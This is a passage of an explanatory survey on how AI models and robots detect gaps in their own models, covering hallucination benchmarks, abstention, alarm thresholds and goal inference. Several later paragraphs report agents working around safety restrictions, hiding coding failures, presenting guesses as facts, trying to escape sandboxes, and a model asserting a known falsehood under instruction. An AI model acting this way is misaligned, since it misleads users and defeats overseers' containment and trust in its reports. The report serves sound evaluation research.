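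One could also object that benchmarks are not to blame, since developers choose their own training rewards and can penalise errors however the public tests score them. Kalai and colleagues can reply that a developer who does this will fall in rankings based on accuracy, as gpt-5-thinking-mini would have. They therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination, which developers could treat as secondary.

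Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30 percent of their questions, and that estimating confidence takes extra computing that is too expensive for a cheap consumer product. The objection has some merit for casual questions, though a chatbot can also hedge or search instead of declining to answer. It is much weaker in medicine or law, where a wrong answer may cost far more than the computing.

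### Tests of whether models decline

Early tests of abstention needed a rule for what counted as admitting ignorance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) compared each sentence of a reply with a list of sentences expressing uncertainty, and counted the reply as uncertain if any similarity passed a threshold. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) added the share of questions a model answered correctly to the share it correctly refused, and called the sum the truthful rate. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, refuses 20 it could not have answered, refuses 10 it could have answered, and gets 20 wrong, its truthful rate is 70 percent. A model that refused every question would get credit only for the ones it could not have answered.

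The truthful rate depends on what a particular model knows, but some questions, including the unanswerable ones in the 2023 test, have no definite answer for anyone. If a problem gives a train's speed and departure time but not the distance, knowing more about trains won't help a model work out when it arrives. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 datasets that included such underspecified questions, as well as questions with false premises, unknown answers, outdated information or answers that depend on opinion. It tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at declining to answer.

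Kirichenko and colleagues also found that training models to reason made them worse at declining questions they could not answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers usually train them on problems whose answers a program can check. This training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, and the decline extended to mathematics and science, its main subjects. Telling the models when to decline helped in practice, but the researchers did not think it fixed the underlying weakness.

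The argument of Kalai and colleagues would predict this result. If every training problem has an answer and only a correct final answer earns a reward, a model never gains by pointing out that a problem is unsolvable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) further supports this, reporting that reasoning models internally distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems but often failed to decline the unsolvable ones. The weakness was therefore at least partly in acting on the signal. This is more hopeful than if the signal were missing, because training can reward a model for using what it already computes. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have changed their training since.

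### When a search does not find the answer

Many assistants now search the web or a company's files and give the model what they find before it answers. It hardly matters whether the model had learned the answer if the documents contain it, but otherwise the model has to recognise that the answer is missing from several pages of relevant-looking text.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of documents as sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer to the question. A page that lists a novelist's books and prizes is relevant to a question about where the novelist was born, but it isn't sufficient. The strongest models of the time usually answered correctly when the documents were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer when they were not.

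Insufficient documents could even make wrong answers more frequent. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, answered 10 percent of questions wrongly when it had no documents and 66 percent when it had insufficient ones, probably because relevant text makes a question look answerable. Kadavath and colleagues had found that P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, rose when they added relevant source material to a question. A model should become more confident if the material contains the answer, but it is dangerous for it to do so if the material only mentions the subject.

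Checking the documents separately worked better. When Joren and colleagues gave a model one example and asked it only whether the documents were sufficient, it agreed with human judges 93 percent of the time. Models often answered correctly even when the documents were insufficient, because they supplied the missing part from memory. The researchers therefore used both the check and the model's confidence to decide when it should decline. This raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percent among the questions that the models still answered.

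A model can have sufficient documents to answer a question and still misreport them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, separates factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, in which a model misstates what a file or a search result contains. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 misstated its inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models. Search has become more reliable in this respect, but the model must now judge whether the search has found enough, instead of whether it already knows the answer.

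### Errors and abstentions in the newest models

In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that models answer without searching. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50 percent. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models at launch scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

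Scores have risen a great deal since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right. The shares in the table follow from these two measures. The row for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' September 2026 results on the earlier version of the questions, where it led with a score of 44. For two models, the published figures give only limits on the shares.

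| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% | at most 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra (earlier questions) | at most 65% | at most 21% | at least 14% | at most 60% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining. Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nothing, Fable leads by 68 to 59. The two score the same when a wrong answer loses about half a point. With a penalty of nine points, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable about −130, although the models might have declined more often if they had been told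 of such a penalty.

A low hallucination rate alone proves little, because a program that declines every question would have a rate of zero. In the September results, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent. The rates also don't measure how often an assistant misleads people in ordinary use, because the questions are unusually hard, the models can't search, and the test has no category for a hedged answer such as "I think it's Leeds, but I'm not sure".

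Results also vary with who runs the test. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public portion of AA-Omniscience and reported a net score of 57, well above Artificial Analysis' figures for Fable 5.1, which has the same weights. The choice of questions probably does not explain the gap, since models score almost the same on the public and private portions. Fable's safeguards may explain some of it, because they pass certain questions to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI revised the hallucination rates in its GPT-6 Astra announcement within hours on launch day, from 4.2 to 2 percent for Astra and from 12.2 to 9.4 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimates.

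Newer models do not always decline to answer more often. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, which left its net score almost unchanged. If each wrong answer had lost more than one point, the newer model would have scored lower. In its July 2026 tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (2026) reported a rise in hallucinations in developers' early tests of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, though such impressions are weaker evidence than results on a fixed set of questions.

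Models can also contradict a belief they have just expressed. On MASK, a test that pressures models to make false statements, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. In its written reasoning it recognised that a claim was false, for example that the moon landing was faked, but it followed instructions to assert it because it judged the harm to be low. Improving the signal would not prevent this kind of error, because the model had already recognised the falsehood.

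On open-ended work, where nobody has a list of correct answers, calibration is harder to measure and seems to be worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise where expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for biological research. Most participants thought they could not have finished in the time allowed without it. But the model often mistook minor variations on existing work for new ideas, and Anthropic called it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". A model has to judge what lies outside everything it has read to recognise that an idea is new, which is much harder than recognising an unfamiliar name.

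### Agents that lack what a task requires

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as editing files and running commands. If the agent lacks a password, a file or a clear instruction, it should look for the missing item, ask for it, or stop. A mistaken assumption does more damage in such a task than in a single answer, because the agent builds later steps on it.

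In *QuestBench*, Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang (2025) gave models problems that each lacked one piece of information, along with a list of questions they could ask. Leading models did well on school mathematics, but chose the right question only 40 to 50 percent of the time in logic and planning. They often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given complete information. A model can evidently reason well from the facts it is given and still fail to notice which fact is missing.

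Experience with agents in 2026 suggests that they often fail to check even when checking takes little effort. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 real sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5. The six recurring kinds of failure included skipping checks that needed almost no effort, presenting guesses as facts, and working around safety restrictions without considering why they were there. The log attributes these failures to poor judgement and a lack of diligence, since the model had the ability to do better. In simulated tests, the later Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

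OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report in *The New Stack* that OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen cautions that the headline does not name the comparison model. A doubling also means little without the starting rate. Owen advises running the tests and reading the changes before accepting the agent's word that the work is done. This is sensible because a failed test exposes the error whether or not the agent had any signal of it.

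Some tasks are impossible with the access an agent has. Anthropic includes such tasks in its simulated audits, and found that they led models to try to get out of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. These models treated the limit as an obstacle to get past, when they should have reported that they couldn't do the task. Mythos 5.1 tried to reach resources outside its sandbox about as often as Opus 5 and much less often than Mythos 5. None of the attempts in the audit succeeded. Anthropic says its audit may have blind spots on impossible tasks, because it has tested only some of the situations in which an agent might face one.

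## When to raise the alarm and what to do next

A warning sign is useful only if someone has decided how strong it must be and what should happen next. Laskey recommends starting model revision when the likelihood ratio against the current model becomes "unacceptably large", but does not say how large that is. The threshold depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a wrong model can do.

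### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose a clinic can send a patient with odd findings to a specialist before acting on its program's diagnosis. The referral costs $c$. If the model does not fit the patient and the clinic acts on it anyway, the loss is $L$. When the probability that the model is inadequate is $p$, skipping the referral costs $pL$ on average, while the referral costs $c$ whether or not anything is wrong. The clinic should therefore refer the patient when $pL > c$, or

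$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

This is a simplified version of Poh and Horvitz's value of refinement. It assumes that the specialist always finds the problem in time to prevent the loss. If the specialist does so only half the time, a referral prevents half as much loss on average, so the threshold doubles.

To use this rule with a likelihood ratio, the clinic has to restate it as odds. The threshold becomes $c$ to $L-c$, and the odds against the model before the findings are $\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$. The findings have to raise the odds from the second figure to the first, so the clinic should check when

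$$\frac{P^o(e)}{P^a(e)} > \frac{c}{L-c} \times \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With a loss of 100 and a referral cost of 10, the threshold is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the starting odds are 1 to 99. The findings must therefore be more than 11 times as probable under the alternative, which is about 3.5 bits on the scale used for conflict scores.

| Prior probability of inadequacy | Cost of checking | Loss from a wrong model | Required ratio | Bits |
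|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 99 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 111 | 6.8 |

In the top row, a check is so cheap that it breaks even before the clinic has any evidence against the model.

In practice a straw model usually has to stand in for the true alternative, which is a large assumption. If the straw model gives the findings a tenth of the probability that the true alternative would, the score is 3.3 bits too low and the program may fail to raise an alarm when it should.

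Laskey's limit on false alarms means that a correct model produces a ratio of 11 or more in at most one case in 11. If ten of 1,000 patients are out of scope, that allows up to 90 false alarms among the other 990. With 90 false alarms, a straw model that catches all ten is right in one alarm in ten, which is the break-even point. If it catches only five, one alarm in 19 is right and the referrals cost more than they save. A clinic that records what its specialists find can compare the share of justified alarms with $c/L$ instead of relying on the straw model's numbers.

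### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one case in 1,000 is out of scope, and a detector flags 90 percent of those cases along with 5 percent of the cases the model handles correctly. In 100,000 cases, 100 are out of scope and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 percent, are justified.

A failure is about 18 times as likely after an alarm as before one, so the detector is of some use. But if a check costs a tenth of the loss it might prevent, the alarms are not worth acting on. They would be if the designer cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.8 percent while still catching 90 percent of failures. If a check costs only a hundredth of the loss, the alarms are worth acting on at the current 5 percent rate, even though more than 98 percent of them are false.

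A much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be justified where out-of-scope cases are common. Among the published cases considered for INTERNIST-1, more than half of which were out of scope, the share would be about 96 percent. A false-alarm rate measured on one group of patients is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an alarm in another.

### How people respond to false alarms

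These calculations assume that someone investigates every alarm. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. Someone who did this with the detector above would investigate about 2 percent of its alarms and find about two of the 100 out-of-scope cases instead of 90.

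Hospital software shows a similar pattern. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. These figures show that a warning on the screen may change very little, but they don't measure harm to patients, because overriding an alert is often the right decision.

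Frequent false alarms do not always have this effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined warnings of possible mid-air collisions. About 45 percent of the alerts were false, but there was no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored the true ones or responded to them later. The controllers could see the aircraft on radar and often acted before the alert sounded.

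People may cope better with false alarms when they can quickly judge an alarm for themselves. Most of the prudence warnings in the thyroid tests were false, but each one showed the unusual value, which a pathologist could often dismiss at a glance. Such explanations make alarms less work to check, so alarms are worth raising at a lower threshold.

### Warning, abstaining or asking for more

The simplest response is to warn the user. A false warning does little harm, but a true one helps only if the user pays attention and has knowledge the program lacks. The program can instead abstain, either by withholding its answer or by passing the case to someone else. This protects even an inattentive user, but it also withholds good answers. If the detector above controlled abstention, the program would decline about 55 cases within its scope for every case outside it.

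Whether the program should warn or abstain depends on the probability $p$ that its model has failed. Suppose using a wrong model causes a loss of 100 units. A warning prevents half of this loss on average, because users ignore half of the warnings, but adds a loss of 1. Abstention prevents all of it but adds a loss of 10. A warning therefore reduces the expected loss by $50p - 1$, and abstention reduces it by $100p - 10$. The program should stay silent when $p$ is below 2 percent, warn between 2 and 18 percent, and abstain above 18 percent.

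Looking for another finding may take less effort, as in Laskey's test for rare cases. Suppose the clinic's program assigns a 10 percent probability that the patient with the rash has an unlisted disease and a 90 percent probability that the patient has disease A. Coughing occurs in 80 percent of patients with A. If the clinic's records show it in 10 percent of patients with unlisted diseases, a cough would lower the probability of an unlisted disease to about 1.4 percent, and its absence would raise it to 33 percent. Asking about a cough takes a few seconds, and either answer could be enough to decide whether to refer the patient. However, the 10 percent rate of coughing comes from other unlisted diseases, which this patient's disease may not resemble.

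### Limiting the influence of a suspect part

Sometimes the evidence points to a fault in one part of a model, such as an unreliable source of data. Ordinary Bayesian updating lets that fault distort the rest of the model, because every piece of evidence can affect every connected variable. *A General Space of Belief Updates for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Networks* (Li, 2023) describes a way to keep the fault from spreading. The modeller divides the network into modules, each built around its own data, and updates the trusted modules before the suspect ones. The result is called a cut posterior because it cuts the flow of information from the suspect modules to the trusted ones.

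Let $\theta$ be a quantity that two modules share, $\phi$ a quantity that appears only in the suspect module, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ the trusted and suspect data. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta,\phi \mid X_1,X_2) = P(\theta \mid X_1,X_2)\,P(\phi \mid \theta,X_2)$$

$$P_{\text{cut}}(\theta,\phi) = P(\theta \mid X_1)\,P(\phi \mid \theta,X_2)$$

The only difference is that the suspect data no longer influence $\theta$.

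Suppose blood tests find an infection in 10 of 100 people, and 300 of 1,000 people who answer a questionnaire say they have had it. A model that treats every answer as accurate would pool the two sources and estimate that 28 percent of people (310 of 1,100) have had the infection. A cut stops the questionnaire from influencing the infection estimate, which stays close to the 10 percent from the blood tests. The model can then use the questionnaire to estimate how much people over-report.

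The cut works only if the modeller distrusts the right source. If the laboratory is at fault, the cut discards the better evidence. Conflict scores and node-splitting can show that two sources disagree, but not which one is wrong.

A network also allows many possible cuts. Li gives algorithms that list them for any Bayesian network. Once the modules and the order of updating are fixed, there are three ways to handle a parameter shared by two modules and ten ways to handle one shared by three. The choices multiply, so ten parameters each shared by three modules allow ten billion combinations. Li sketches a random search through the possibilities that is practical for reasonably small networks.

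### Searching for a better model

A warning, an abstention or a cut leaves the faulty model in place for the next patient. Laskey proposed a simple procedure for replacing it, called search and revise, in *The Bounded Bayesian*. The program keeps two models at a time, the current one and an alternative. For each new case it does the following:

1. It makes a forecast with the current model.
2. It draws a new alternative at random from a set of candidates, each of which has some chance of selection.
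3. It multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability that the model gives to all the data so far.
4. It keeps whichever model has the larger product.

The program never has to add up these products over every candidate, which would take too much computation.

Suppose the current model gives each forecast a 90 percent chance of coming true and has a prior of 90 percent, while the alternative gives each forecast a 70 percent chance and has a prior of 5 percent. If seven of the first ten forecasts come true, the data are 4.6 times as probable under the alternative, but its prior is 18 times smaller, so the program keeps the current model. If 14 of 20 come true, the ratio rises to 21.6, which exceeds 18, and the program switches. Laskey notes that the procedure can behave like science as Thomas Kuhn described it, with long periods of small adjustments and an occasional sudden change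 of theory.

She proved that if one of a finite set of candidates is correct, and the search returns to every candidate infinitely often, the program's forecasts converge to those of the correct model with probability 1. The proof relies on each candidate's posterior probability eventually settling near a limit. From then on, once the program has found a model with the highest limit, it never exchanges it for one with a lower limit. The chance of trying the correct model can be tiny, and can even shrink over time, as long as the search keeps returning to it.

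The program may take a long time to find the correct model. If it picks evenly among 1,000 candidates, it will need 1,000 cases on average just to try the correct one. Laskey says that good short-term forecasts require diagnostics that use the current model's failures to suggest what to try next. The easily computed inadequacy indicators could therefore guide the search as well as start it.

The theorem also requires the program to remember all its past data, including every variable that any future candidate might use. Laskey considered this doubtful. Storage is much cheaper today, but a program still cannot store measurements that nobody took. If recognising disease C depends on a blood test that the clinic never ordered, the clinic cannot tell how well a model of C would have fitted its earlier patients. Laskey suggested that the procedure is more realistic for a group of forecasters who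 each keep a running score. A newcomer can then interview one forecaster after another and stay with the best so far, without needing the original data.

Laskey's other version allows forgetting by comparing the two models only on the cases in a trial period. Its forecasts do not converge, because an unlucky trial can always displace a good model. If the correct model forecasts 90 percent, its rival forecasts 70 percent and the two have equal priors, a ten-case trial drops the correct model 26 percent of the time. A 50-case trial drops it about 2.5 percent of the time, but a program that starts with a bad model also keeps it for longer. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and lengthening them.

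Both versions need an adequate model among their candidates. Without one, the full-memory version usually settles on the least bad candidate, as ordinary Bayesian updating does. A clinic whose candidates are all networks of A and B could therefore search forever without finding C. Forgetting may even help when no candidate is correct and conditions change slowly, because the program can switch to whichever model works at the time.

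### Robots with an incomplete list of goals

Research on robots that work with people shows how a system can combine detection and response. These robots often assume that a person is pursuing one of a list of goals, and they infer which one from the person's movements. If the person wants something else, ordinary Bayesian updating favours whichever listed goal fits least badly, just as the clinic's program chose A.

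Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking. The drone assumes that people tend to take efficient routes to their destinations. If $Q(x,u)$ is the value of taking step $u$ from position $x$, in this case minus the length of the resulting route, then

$$P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

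When $\beta$ is zero, every step is equally likely, and when it is large, the best step is almost certain. Researchers usually fix $\beta$ and read it as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the drone's confidence in its own model of the person. They consider about ten possible values of $\beta$ and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step.

Suppose the person can take one of two steps, one of which makes the route a metre shorter. The probability that they choose the shorter route is 99.995 percent if $\beta$ is 10 and 51 percent if it is 0.05. If the drone starts by treating both values as equally likely, the probability of the low value rises to 99.99 percent when the person takes the longer route, but the probability of the high value rises only to 66 percent when they take the shorter one. Confidence therefore falls much faster than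 it grows. The drone also gradually gives less weight to old observations, which lets its confidence recover.

When confidence is low, the drone's prediction spreads over more of the room. Its planner rejects any point on a path where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1 percent, so the drone keeps away from more places without needing a separate alarm. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a path's risk by its riskiest moment underestimates the risk of the whole path, but the drone replans continually as the person moves.

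A simulation replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people, who therefore could not react to the drone. In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about. The drone with adjustable confidence almost always kept a safe distance. It reached its goal sooner than drones with confidence $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 or 10, and both of those came closer to the person. In another setting, people walked to a destination missing from the drone's list. All three drones kept similar distances, but the adjustable one was several seconds faster. When the model was complete, the three performed about equally well.

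### Learning from a push

A robot that learns from people can make a more lasting mistake. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup and updates its goals when someone pushes it. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no variable for distance from people. If the push also brings the cup nearer the table, the robot infers that the person wants the cup lower.

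Bobu and colleagues look for a sign of this in the effort behind the push. Someone who wanted the cup lower would simply have pushed down. If $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about, and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, the robot estimates its confidence as

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

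Suppose $k$ is 7 and the push has a squared size of 4. If the gentlest equivalent has a squared size of 3.5, confidence is 7. If most of the push is sideways and the gentlest equivalent has a squared size of 0.5, confidence is 1.

The robot converts this figure into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the probability that a known feature explains the push. It then changes its goals by

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\, w\,(\Phi_H - \Phi_R)$$

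where $\hat\theta$ is how much the robot thinks each feature matters, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $\Phi_H - \Phi_R$ is the change in features that the push produced. If $w$ is 1, the robot learns from the push as usual. If it is 0, the robot keeps its old goals. To convert confidence into a weight, the researchers needed examples of pushes whose purpose they already knew.

These came from 12 people who each tried to correct a particular feature. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had a variable for that feature (p = 0.0017). Another 12 people then used the learning robot on four tasks. When they corrected something the robot had no variable for, it stayed significantly closer to the ideal behaviour than a robot that learned from every push did (p = 0.001). When they corrected a feature it had a variable for, the difference was not significant (p = 0.9991), though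 12 people are too few to show that the methods are equally good.

In a questionnaire, participants reported significantly less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but did not rate it significantly higher on completing the task as they wanted. Both results are to be expected, because the method prevents damage to what the robot already knows but cannot teach it the missing goal.

### Human error or a missing goal

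An inefficient push can also come from a clumsy person. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, examined this problem with full demonstrations, in which people guided the arm from a shelf to a table. The robot kept a joint belief $b(\theta,\beta)$ over 19 combinations of three known features (efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop) and nine levels of confidence from 0.01 to 100. It could raise a flag when no combination deserved much confidence:

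$$\arg\max_\beta\, b(\beta \mid \theta) < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Multiplying $\theta$ by ten and dividing $\beta$ by ten leaves the predictions unchanged, so the researchers fixed the length of $\theta$ to make the confidence levels comparable.

Twelve people took part. When they tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the right goal with high confidence. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, which was not on the robot's list, confidence was low for every goal. Two other conditions were less encouraging:

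- From a different starting position, some people's paths avoided both their bodies and the laptop. The robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop, which was a missed failure.
- When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually. The mathematically best path drops it to the table at once, so their demonstrations looked like mistakes, although the goal was on the list.

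More data helped in both conditions. All 12 demonstrations together identified the table goal with reasonable confidence. They also lowered confidence in the laptop explanation, because some people had ignored the laptop while steering around their own bodies. But Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot with a rich enough set of goals may always find one that fits the latest demonstration. It then needs many varied demonstrations to rule out any wrong goal. Their method also can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong assumption about how people choose their movements.

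Researchers have suggested different responses for different jobs. A robot that shares a task with a person could stop and ask. A robot that people occasionally correct by pushing it could ignore a push it cannot explain and carry on. A planner could give more weight to the goals it is surer of. Only asking could reveal what the robot's model lacks, and more recent research has concentrated on it.

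### Asking the person

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own confidence level, $\beta_i$. In its model, a demonstration depends only on the product of $\beta_i$ and the feature's importance, $\theta_i$. If a person's paths pass a laptop at widely varying distances, the product is close to zero, but the robot cannot tell from any number of such demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping a cup upright.

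Their robot measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares that with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter. It then names the feature it is unsure about, for example "distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered people's goals significantly better than asking about random features or collecting more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which preferences to ask a person about.

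In both methods, the robot starts with a list of candidate features, so it can find a goal that the person neglected to demonstrate only if that goal is on the list. The robot in Merker and colleagues' study also has to consider every subset of the list, and even ten features have 1,024 subsets. A language model narrows the choice by picking out the features people are likely to care about.

Asking a question also interrupts the person. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes inference without a fixed set of goals, in which the robot asks for clarification when the expected gain in information outweighs the disruption. This resembles the $c/L$ rule, with the disruption as $c$.

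*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method for revising a robot's model when it doesn't fit. A person watches the robot and says what is wrong, for example "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's existing features can explain the complaint. If not, it proposes a new feature and writes the code to measure it. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronic devices, or remove one that no longer matters. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each remaining feature.

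Adding features is not always enough; a system sometimes has to broaden the ones it has. In a simulated kitchen and a landscape with lava, an earlier method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. The new method consistently earned higher rewards than the alternatives. Its experiments used GPT-4o, which is far behind current language models.

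This comes closest to letting the robot both detect and correct a flaw in its own model, because the language model can supply a variable that the robot's designers left out. But a person still has to notice the problem and describe it. The language model may also wrongly attribute the complaint to existing features, which leaves the missing goal out of the robot's model.
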